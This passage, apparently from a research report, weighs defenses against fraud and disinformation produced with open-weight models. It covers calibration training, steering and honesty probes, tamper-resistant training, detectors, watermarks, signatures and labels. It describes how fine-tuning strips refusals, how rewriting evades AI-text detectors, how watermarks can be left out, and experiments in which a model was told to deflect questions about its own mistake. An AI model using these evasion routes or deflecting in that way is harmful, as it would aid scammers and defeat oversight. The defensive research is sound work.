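Open-weight models may offer gangs lower costs and more control. Insiders said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a hosted model. A gang running an open model on its own hardware would avoid usage fees and have no account for a provider to close. But the results might be less consistent. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison in which commercial models generally wrote more persuasive phishing messages, while open models varied more in how persuasive and natural they sounded.

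### Tone compared with labor, translation and personal detail

A common view is that AI helps fraudsters mainly by making it easier to translate, send more messages and personalize them, and that tone is secondary. The interviews partly support this. Insiders used ChatGPT to write to victims in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, and to draft replies based on a victim's earlier messages. Some operations had begun testing whether one worker could handle several conversations at once.

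But tone is hard to separate from these other uses. A good translation has to sound like a native speaker, and a message that mentions a coworker has to sound like someone from the same office. Evidence from Francia and colleagues suggests that personal detail matters more than style, but their experiment varied only the detail, and what they learned about style came from participants' comments. Chen and colleagues say that models can invent plausible personal details when real ones are missing, though nobody has established whether invented details work as well.

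A simple calculation shows when tone would matter more. If p is the chance that a target pays, L the average loss and c the cost of the conversation, then

profit per target = p × L − c

If one target in a hundred pays an average of $4,000, and each conversation costs $50 in labor, the fraudster loses $10 per target. A better tone that increased the number who pay by a fifth would reduce the loss to $2. Cutting the cost of a conversation to $10 would instead produce a profit of $30. Once a conversation costs only $1, further savings can add at most $1 per target, while the same improvement in tone adds $8.

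These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds more generally. While people still do most of the work, as in the operations Gressel and colleagues studied, cheaper labor probably matters more than tone. If AI makes long conversations almost free, fraudsters will be able to increase their profit per target only by persuading more people to pay or by taking more from each victim.

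## Defenses inside the model

Developers can build defenses against false certainty into a model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to keep them on. A clinic that wants its chatbot to admit doubt has reason to keep them, while a fraud gang running the same weights can switch them off. Defenses meant to stop the gang must therefore withstand attempts to remove them, as well as work well for users like the clinic.

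### Training a model to express doubt

Calibration training changes a model's weights so that its expressed confidence matches some measure of its reliability. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a confidence score for every sentence they write. The score should match how consistently the model would say the same thing if asked again. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses, software rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

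Their new step also rewards the model for judging its own performance accurately. Let F be the share of sentences in a response whose scores are close to the model's real consistency, and let G be the model's own guess at that share. Then

Z = 1 − (G − F)²

If a response has better-matched scores than average, the training multiplies its lead over the average by 1 + Z. Suppose three of its four sentences have well-matched scores, so F is 0.75. A correct guess of 0.75 gives Z = 1 and doubles the lead, while a guess of 0.25 gives Z = 0.75 and multiplies the lead by 1.75.

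A separate model then rewrites each response, replacing the scores with hedges that suit the reader. Liu and colleagues measured the match between stated confidence and consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten sets of questions. Training raised it from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3 8B, and the rewritten versions scored almost the same. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a prompt designed to improve its calibration, scored 0.61. Accuracy also rose, from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen.

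The method requires training and a second model to process every answer. Consistency is also an imperfect guide to truth, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will still sound sure. After reinforcement learning without the self-assessment step, Llama's confidence matched its consistency less closely (0.77) but tracked correctness better. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, was 0.20 instead of 0.26.

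Keeping the rewriting separate lets an honest operator change the style of the hedges without retraining the model. But it also keeps the hedges out of the weights, so anyone who runs the trained model can skip the rewriting.

### Monitoring and correcting activations

An operator can also check a model's activations while it writes and correct them where necessary. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on honesty in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They told Llama 3.3 70B that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect questions about the mistake. They used 50 scenarios with honest and dishonest answers to train a probe that could tell the two apart.

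For each token, the software computes how far the activation h lies along the probe's direction v, which is one unit long:

ρ = h · v

If ρ is below a threshold m, the software moves the activation to a target position s, and otherwise leaves it alone:

h′ = h + (s − ρ) v

With a threshold of 2 and a target of 5, a token with an activation of 1 moves to 5, while a token at 3 stays at 3. Ordinary steering would shift both by the same amount. Another version reflects the activation across the threshold, so a token at 1 moves to 3 and a token at 1.8 moves to 2.2.

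At the best settings, ordinary steering and the two selective versions raised honesty scores to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence around 87 to 89. Ordinary steering damaged the model's general abilities most and made it repeat itself in long conversations. The reflecting version preserved those abilities best. The version with a fixed target preserved them nearly as well, but Llama lost some ability when the researchers steered it for honesty.

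Herbster and colleagues corrected evasion, not overconfidence. The closest method for tone is the calibration method from Ji and colleagues. An operator could in principle run an accuracy probe on every sentence and add doubt only where the probe predicts an error, but none of these studies tried this.

Corrective steering runs as extra software alongside the model. The weights work without it, so it protects users only if their operator chooses to install it. The same formula would also work in reverse, moving tokens that express doubt toward certainty.

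### Models that detect steering

Training a model to detect when someone has altered its activations might provide a defense that is distributed with the weights. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect injected steering directions and name the concept each one represented, such as London. They trained each model on 500 concepts and tested it on 121 others. Before training, no model detected more than about 8% of injections. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of the unfamiliar concepts and correctly named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the trained models raised a false alarm.

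Detection depends on how far the injection stands out from normal variation in the activations. If activations usually vary along the injected direction with a standard deviation of σ, and the direction is one unit long, the strength of the signal is roughly

signal = α / σ

This predicts a fairly sharp threshold, and Gemma 2 9B showed one. Its detection rate rose from zero at an injection strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2, so a small change of tone might go unnoticed. Detection also depends on how the direction is found. When the researchers used principal component analysis, which looks for the directions along which activations vary most, Gemma detected only 1% of injections.

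Fonseca Rivera and Africa then tested whether detection helped models resist. They asked five of the models 150 trivia questions while steering them toward a specific wrong answer. All five gave that answer more often after the detection training than before it:

| Model | Injections detected after training | Steered to the wrong answer before training | Steered to the wrong answer after training |
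|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Part of this increase is less alarming than it looks. Under very strong steering, the trained models stayed fluent and gave the chosen wrong answer, while the original models often became too incoherent to give it. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent.

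A model that can detect an injection can't necessarily resist it, because the two tasks require different computations. The model can detect an injection just by registering that something has changed, but to resist it, the model would have to identify the added vector α r and cancel its effect before choosing the next word. The training rewarded correct reports and never rewarded correct answers under steering. In Gemma, the later layers gradually turned different injected directions toward one shared direction that triggers the report, but this did not remove the injection's influence on the answer.

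The training also had harmful side effects. Gemma's score on a general knowledge test fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%.

A misuser could ignore the warning. It appears when someone asks the model about an injection, and the person able to ask is the one steering the model. The victim of a scam sees only the finished message. Detection might be more useful to an honest customer who rents a model from a hosting company and suspects interference, although a dishonest host could also alter the reply. Detection doesn't help against someone who sets the tone with a written instruction, because there is no injection to detect.

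Some large models resist steering a little without special training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models toward irrelevant topics, for example toward body positions during a question about probability. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Adding an instruction to get back on track raised Llama's rate to 14.8%.

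This resistance would probably do little to stop a change of tone, since a confident answer to the right question is still on topic. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that the model cannot distinguish hostile steering from helpful steering. A model that resisted both would hinder the clinic's steering as much as the gang's.

### Training that resists tampering

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but a modest amount of fine-tuning can undo this. Several research groups have tried to make refusals harder to remove by simulating the tampering during training.

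*Patcher*, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), repeats two stages. In one, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the resulting change in the weights, δ. In the other, it trains the original weights θ to give safe responses both with and without that change:

loss = ½ L(θ + δ) + ½ L(θ)

L measures how poorly the model predicts the safe responses. Earlier methods calculated a new δ for every defensive step, so long simulated attacks required too much computation. Patcher uses the same δ for 1,000 steps.

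The researchers then attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by fine-tuning it for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. With Patcher, the model then gave harmful answers to 18% of the requests on one benchmark, compared with 56% with ordinary safety training. When the harmful examples came from an unfamiliar dataset, the figures were 71% and 76%, so Patcher had almost no advantage. Patcher also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long to train.

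Independent tests suggest caution about such results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses. They searched for the most damaging version of each attack that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

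Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defenses to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some defenses also lowered the model's performance. A publicly released model with a defense called TAR scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Defenses did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. In the best case, a defense reduced harmfulness after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07.

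The benchmark predates Patcher, so nobody has yet run the same tests on it. But Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defenses resist thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses last only several hundred. A defense that lasts several hundred steps might stop an accidental loss of safeguards or a careless amateur, but someone with the data and hardware to run that many steps can easily run more.

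### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data has held up better, because a little fine-tuning can't recover knowledge the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in one version they then used a small classifier to clear the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated knowledge.

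The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. That is more than ten times what earlier methods withstood, but O'Brien and colleagues say it isn't very much in absolute terms. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The researchers think collecting good data may be the harder part for an attacker, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

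Filtered models could still easily use the answer when the prompt included a passage containing it. Adding a defense that scrambles how a model handles the subject blocked this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with training against the unwanted knowledge, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. After medical documents were filtered out, every 50 steps of normal training were followed by one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model. The method did some extra damage to the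 model's knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject.

The 2.09 million tokens can't be compared directly with the 300 million in the earlier study. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to catch up at predicting text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about a narrower subject. The studies also used different filters and models of different sizes. The factor of 20 is a fair comparison because it comes from models of the same size under the same test.

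A study of models that work with proteins instead of words, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. It also calls robust protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

### Why the same approach fails for tone

These successes all involve knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for propensities, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, which don't require any particular fact. They cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. None of these studies tried to filter out a confident tone, but tone closely fits the description of a propensity.

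Much ordinary text, such as encyclopedias, recipes, train timetables and first-aid manuals, consists mostly of confident statements. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8% to 9% of training documents, but a filter for confident prose would have to remove much of what people have written. A model trained on the rest might be unable to write "The museum closes at five on Sundays", even when given the opening hours.

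Official-sounding text presents the same difficulty. A fake bank message works because it resembles a real one, and a bank that uses a model for customer service needs the model to write genuine messages in the same style. Removing letters from banks, courts and tax offices from the training data would prevent legitimate uses as well as fraudulent ones.

Even a model with little confident prose in its training data could probably learn the style quickly. A few paragraphs of assertive text in the prompt would show it how to write that way, just as the filtered biology models could use a passage in the prompt. A small amount of fine-tuning would probably work too, as it did for persuasion attempts in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

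Tamper-resistant training needs examples of requests that the model should refuse, but "state this clearly and without hedging" is a reasonable request. A developer could instead simulate the removal of hedges and train the model to keep them, but a misuser could defeat this without tampering with the model. They could delete "I think" from the finished text or have a second model do it, just as Liu, Caciularu and colleagues used a second model to add hedges.

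A model's refusal to write an obvious scam or a false news story could remain after release, at least for a while. This would be useful, but it depends on the model recognizing the purpose of the request, and a misuser can ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid bill without mentioning that the bill is fake.

### Adjustable by owners, resistant to misusers

An ideal open-weight model would let its owner adjust it but would prevent a misuser from doing so. Hoscilowicz calls the tension between these aims a safety–security dilemma.

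The best argument for keeping models adjustable is that honest users need the controls more than misusers do. Open-weight models are often overconfident when released, and steering or further training can correct this. Researchers could develop these corrections because they had access to the weights. A clinic that can't send patient records to an outside company needs to make such changes on its own machines. Locking the controls would prevent this work, but a misuser could still change the tone with an instruction or by editing the text afterward.

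The best argument for resistance is that future uses are hard to predict, and a developer can't recall a released model after someone finds a way to make it more deceptive. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was already public when researchers used a reward model to make it more persuasive. Many honest users could get the adjustments they need from a hosted service that monitors for abuse. Even a weak barrier would stop some would-be fraudsters, since many have little technical skill.

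There is a strong case for making models resist fine-tuning on dangerous knowledge, because few honest users need a general-purpose model to know the missing facts. Patcher also suggests that a model can resist harmful fine-tuning and still learn from harmless examples, at least when the harmful and harmless examples differ in content. The argument for adjustability is stronger for tone, because the same example can serve both honest and dishonest uses. A thousand confident and polite letters would train a debt adviser's assistant as well as a debt scammer's, so no technical barrier in the model can block one and allow the other.

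Technical attempts to give the owner special control have not avoided the problem. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a model that its developers trained from the start for robust control. An attacker who could alter the model's activations weakened that control about as much as they weakened ordinary steering. Another idea is to encrypt the weights so that people can run a model but not modify it. Hoscilowicz notes that the most direct method is still far too slow for large models. People could also still manipulate an encrypted model through its prompt.

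### Choices before release

Little in the model can stop a determined misuser once the weights are released, so the developer's most important decision is whether to release them. According to Hoscilowicz, keeping the weights private is the only widely used way to give builders control while limiting attackers' control.

As a compromise, a developer might stage access to a model by offering it through a hosted service for several months, then giving the weights to selected researchers, and only then publishing them. Each stage gives the developer a chance to find problems while it can still fix or withdraw the model. Misusers may behave differently when they know that a provider can see them, so little misuse on a hosted service is only weak evidence that open release would be safe. The delay also achieves little if people can already download a similar model, and others may release one while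 the developer waits.

A persuasion test before release would provide more direct evidence. Testers could randomly assign people to talk to the new model, an existing open-weight model or a control chatbot, and compare their beliefs or actions afterward. The comparison with an existing model matters most, because the release adds risk only to the extent that the new model is more persuasive than those misusers already have.

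Such tests need many participants to detect small differences. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 × (σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. In the study by Velez and colleagues, opinions on basic income had a standard deviation of about 34% of the scale. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 2 points out of 100 would take about 4,600 people per group. Measuring each person's opinion beforehand can reduce this considerably.

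The developer should also test the model as a misuser would run it, because a test of the original chat version would miss the effect of later changes. Testers could prompt the model for more facts, fine-tune it and select its most persuasive replies. They could also vary its expressed confidence while keeping the claims the same, to find out whether tone makes the replies more persuasive. A small donation or a petition signature would indicate the risk of fraud better than a change of opinion would.

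If a model proves much more persuasive than anything already available, its developer has few good options besides withholding the weights. The developer can't filter out the general knowledge that helps a model persuade people without ruining the model for legitimate users. Unless the law sets a limit, the developer decides how persuasive is too persuasive, and that limit is more credible if it is announced before the developer sees the test results.

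## Defenses on platforms and for readers

A message written with an open-weight model still has to reach someone. An email service or social network can examine the text, a platform or bank can examine the sender's behavior, and the reader can decide whether to believe the message. The weakest of these defenses depend on the sender's cooperation, and someone running their own model has no reason to cooperate.

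### Detecting AI-written text

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes one that averages the log-probability a language model gives to each token:

score = (1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens. Language models tend to produce likely words, so a high score suggests that AI wrote the text, but predictable human writing, such as a routine legal notice, can also score high. The Binoculars method compares the predictions of two related models to account for this. Commercial detectors such as GPTZero are neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI text.

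General-purpose models have caught up with these specialized tools. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who had written each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a leading commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts.

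Detectors do worse when a person supplies the ideas and AI writes or polishes the prose, as when workers in scam compounds paste rough drafts into ChatGPT. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 81% of such texts, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro recognized 62%. Some of these misses reflect disagreement about what counts as AI text, because the category includes texts in which AI changed only about 2% of the words. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) concludes that a detector should suit a particular use, and that false alarms remain a major problem even for detectors trained to avoid them.

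Rewriting can defeat AI-text detectors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a commercial rewriting tool brought Pangram's scores close to zero, and the correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores fell from 0.74 to 0.19. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites evidence that some models' output looks human to commercial detectors even without rewriting. Rewriting can also cause detectors to flag honest writers. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), some detectors set to flag 1% of human text flagged as much as 20% of it after paraphrasing.

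Desai and colleagues found that models treat hedged claims as a sign of AI prose. Removing hedges from a model's text might therefore make it look slightly more human, though they did not test this.

Detectors rarely identify the open-weight model behind a text. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of texts from eight other companies. It attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to Anthropic's Claude, perhaps because Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's output. An investigator who relied on this method could ask the wrong company for logs.

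The ability to identify anonymous writers also threatens honest people's privacy. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. A platform that used such a model to look for propaganda could expose users who have good reasons to write under a pseudonym.

### When most messages are honest

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious messages are rare. Suppose a platform handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

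| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 |

The share of flags that are right is

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

These rates are realistic for detecting AI text. In *MELD* (2026), three commercial detectors caught between 93% and 98% of AI-written texts when set to flag 1% of human-written ones.

With a lower false-alarm rate, such as the 0.01% that Gemini 4 Carbon achieved, the platform would get only about 100 false alarms, and 90% of its flags would be right. But Desai and colleagues measured that rate on documents they trusted to be human-written. Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram judged human, and at that rate only 16% of the platform's flags would be right. Some of those articles may have been AI-written, so Carbon's actual false-alarm rate is uncertain.

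A bigger problem is that the example treats "AI-written" and "malicious" as the same thing. Suppose AI also wrote 20% of the honest messages. A detector that catches 95% of AI text would flag about 190,000 of them, and only one flagged message in 200 would be malicious, even if the detector never mistook human writing for AI. As more honest people write with AI, its use will become weaker evidence of a sender's intentions. A platform can reasonably use such flags to choose messages for review, but not to delete them.

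### Detecting persuasion

A platform could instead look for persuasion, whoever wrote the text. The usual method is to ask a language model whether a passage is meant to persuade. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tests this method with Persuaficial, a new benchmark of about 65,000 AI-written texts in six languages. Four models produced the texts from persuasive passages written by people, including news articles, diplomats' posts and Reddit arguments. The models paraphrased each passage, made its persuasion subtler or more intense, or wrote a new text from a summary.

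Four detectors had to distinguish these texts from an equal number of non-persuasive human passages. The researchers scored them by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of persuasive texts that the detector catches.

| English texts | Average change in F1 from human-written texts | F1 on news, GPT-4.1 Mini | F1 on news, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
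|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | – | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrased | −0.67% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Subtler persuasion | −20.42% | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Intensified persuasion | +5.33% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Written from a summary | +9.75% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The same pattern appeared in the other five languages. Paraphrasing barely changed the scores, so AI authorship alone did not hide persuasion, but making the persuasion subtler did.

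The scores look better than they are. With equal numbers of persuasive and non-persuasive texts, a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. On the human-written Reddit arguments, the four detectors had F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.67, no better than flagging everything. But they were fairly small models, now at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. On the related task of judging who wrote a text and who supplied its ideas, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 27% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 91% for the best model in late 2026.

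The subtler texts used "might" and plain statements more often, while the intensified ones had more comparatives and superlatives. Someone trying to avoid detection would therefore have to give up emphasis. That may barely reduce how persuasive their texts are, since emphatic answers were no more persuasive than plain ones in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, although hedged answers were less persuasive. Modzelewski and colleagues did not test whether the subtler texts still changed readers' minds.

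Even better persuasion detectors could not distinguish fraudulent appeals from honest ones. Charities, health agencies and election candidates all write persuasively, and a message impersonating a bank may contain no argument at all.

### Watermarks when the sender runs the model

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI-written text. In a common scheme, a secret key selects part of the vocabulary, called the green list, before the model writes each token. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The detector counts them and computes

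z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here g is the number of green tokens, T the total number of tokens and γ the share of the vocabulary on each green list. If γ is 0.25, a 200-token text without a watermark should contain about 50 green tokens. A text with 80 would have a z of 4.9, and a text without a watermark would score that high by chance less than once in a million.

A watermark added during token selection works for a hosted model because the company controls the software that picks the tokens. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains that whoever runs an open-weight model can pick tokens from the original scores and leave the watermark out. The researchers therefore tested watermarks that developers build into the weights. Most survived some common modifications, such as compressing the model, merging it with another or fine-tuning it,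 but none survived them all.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, came closer by changing the weights of the last layer, which turns activations into token scores. Their detector compares the published model with the original:

score = (1/T) Σ log [p_watermarked(token | earlier tokens) / p_original(token | earlier tokens)]

A high score means the watermarked model was more likely than the original to write the text. With Llama 2 7B, the method caught at least 99% of watermarked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. After another model paraphrased the watermarked texts, the method still caught 91% of those from Llama 2 7B and 79% of those from Mistral 7B.

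Fine-tuning Llama to follow instructions hardly affected watermark detection when the model continued news articles, but cut detection to 70% when it answered requests. Someone misusing the model would mostly make requests. Further training intended to erase the watermark also weakened it. Most of the tests used 200-token passages, and a scam text message is usually much shorter, so a detector has less text to measure.

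OpenStamp also requires the developer to keep the original weights private, so it can't protect models that are already public.

Bakshi and colleagues' watermark could still help trace text from careless users of future models. If CopyCop's operators had used a watermarked model, the watermark would have given investigators better evidence about the model than a stray remark about a knowledge cutoff.

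### Proving that a genuine message is genuine

A provenance label records where a piece of content came from and how it was made. Labels meant to mark AI text have the same weakness as watermarks, because the sender can leave them off. They work better for marking genuine messages, because the senders want people to recognize those messages as genuine.

A bank can sign its messages with a private key, and the recipient's software can check the signature with the matching public key. A fraudster who copies the bank's tone still can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

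How much a missing signature reveals depends on how consistently the bank signs. If it signs a share s of its genuine messages and no fake carries a valid signature, then an unsigned message multiplies the odds of a fake by

1 / (1 − s)

A missing signature doubles the odds that a message is fake if the bank signs half its messages, and raises them a hundredfold if it signs 99%. A bank that sometimes contacts customers through an unsigned text message or an outside marketing company weakens this protection.

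A signature identifies a sender without showing that the message is true. CopyCop could sign every article on a fake news site under that site's name. A fraudster could also steal a bank employee's account or register a web address that looks like the bank's, so readers need software that clearly shows who signed a message.

### Accounts, domains and payments

Defenses can use signals such as the age of the account that sent a message, the server that hosts its link or the bank account that receives the money. Changing how confident the message sounds doesn't change these signals, so the defenses work the same way whether the operator used steering, fine-tuning or no AI at all.

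Shared infrastructure is one useful signal for detecting disinformation. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* reports that when the CopyCop network loses a domain, copies of the site appear elsewhere, often within the same ranges of internet addresses. An investigator who finds one fake newspaper can therefore search nearby addresses for others. Recorded Future advises governments to monitor new domain registrations and hosting to find clusters of fake sites before they gain an audience.

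It gives no figures on how many sites such monitoring finds, how early it finds them or how many innocent sites it flags. Because copies exist, removing a single domain may also achieve little. Removing the whole cluster would force the operators to find new hosting, which is a bigger burden than rewording an article.

Social networks can look for coordination among accounts. When many new accounts post the same claim within a few hours, their timing stands out even if a model has worded every post differently. Real supporters of a cause also post around the same time, so platforms also need evidence such as shared devices or payment methods.

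Behavioral signals are especially useful alongside text analysis because the two tend to make different mistakes. In the base-rate example, suppose the platform runs a behavioral check on its 10,940 flagged messages, and this check also catches 95% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If the two checks make errors independently, about 902 malicious and 100 honest messages would remain flagged, so 90% of the flags would be right instead of 9%. Adding a second text detector would help much less, because the same unusual writing style could fool both detectors.

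Banks can intervene later, when the victim tries to pay. They can compare a payment with the customer's usual behavior, show a warning or hold the money for a few hours. Delay counteracts urgency by giving the customer time to call a relative or the company that supposedly wrote to them. But it also inconveniences honest customers, so holding a payment is worthwhile only if

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the payment is fraudulent, q the chance that the delay stops a fraud, L the amount and c the cost of delaying an honest payment. Suppose a $4,000 transfer to a new recipient has a 2% chance of being fraudulent and a delay stops half of such frauds. The delay saves $40 on average, which justifies $5 of inconvenience to the customer. For a $40 payment with the same risk, it would save only 40 cents.

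These numbers are invented, and q probably varies greatly between frauds. A delay of a few hours may expose a fake call from a bank, but a romance scam victim who has trusted the scammer for weeks may wait and then confirm the transfer. The retired physician in Heiding and Lermen's phishing study avoided a loss because his bank declined a payment, but we can learn little from one case about how often this happens. A bank could measure q by delaying a random half of the payments it considers suspicious and comparing the losses.

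Warnings on the payment screen are cheaper than delays but easier to ignore. A warning that appears on every transfer will nearly always be a false alarm, and customers may stop reading it. A warning that names the specific trick, such as a caller who asks the customer to move money to a "safe account", lets them compare it with their own situation.

### AI labels

Platforms can label messages as AI-generated. Labels make people somewhat more skeptical, but the evidence that they make messages less persuasive is weak.

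In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for policies such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages increased support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The labels made no significant difference, even though 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by an estimated 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, so a small reduction is possible but a large one is unlikely.

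Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed an article about universal basic income to a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. Half of them also saw a note saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale and reduced interest in the policy, but not support for it. People can evidently doubt a source and still accept its argument, as some readers of Russian and Iranian propaganda did in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment.

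Labels that warn of deception may work better. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In their first experiment, labeling the image "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and labeling it "manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label that disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. These results may not apply to text, because people may take images as direct evidence of an event.

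An AI label can also reduce trust in true content. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which labeling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate whether they were true or false. What matters for protecting readers is the difference between the two:

discernment = average belief in true messages − average belief in false messages

If readers rate true messages at 70 and false ones at 40, their discernment is 30 points. A label that lowers both ratings by 4 points leaves discernment at 30, so it makes readers more suspicious but no better at recognizing falsehoods.

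Labels could make discernment worse because honest senders are more likely to use them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. Someone running an open-weight model can avoid this loss of trust by not disclosing it, and laws that require labels can't easily prevent this. Unlabeled messages may even benefit. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items make the items without warnings seem more credible. The effect persisted even when researchers explained the labeling policy to participants.

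Platforms would avoid part of this problem by labeling content as false or misleading instead of as AI-generated. Warnings on disputed content reduce belief and sharing, but only modestly, and the effect depends on the wording and on whether readers trust the issuer. Someone also has to check the claim first, which takes longer than generating another one with a model.

### Training readers

Training can prepare people for false messages. In psychological inoculation, researchers warn people that someone may try to mislead them and then show them a weakened example of the tactic. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people that tested how long the protection lasts.

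In one experiment, participants estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. After reading a misleading petition, their average estimate fell from 84% to 80%. Among those who had first read an inoculation message, it rose from 85% to 92%, so the message probably informed them as well as protecting them. Another experiment used a game in which people learn common manipulation techniques by spreading fictional misinformation. The table shows the difference between trained and untrained groups in standard deviations:

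| Training | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one false claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| The same text, read again after about 8 days | – | – | 0.48 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |

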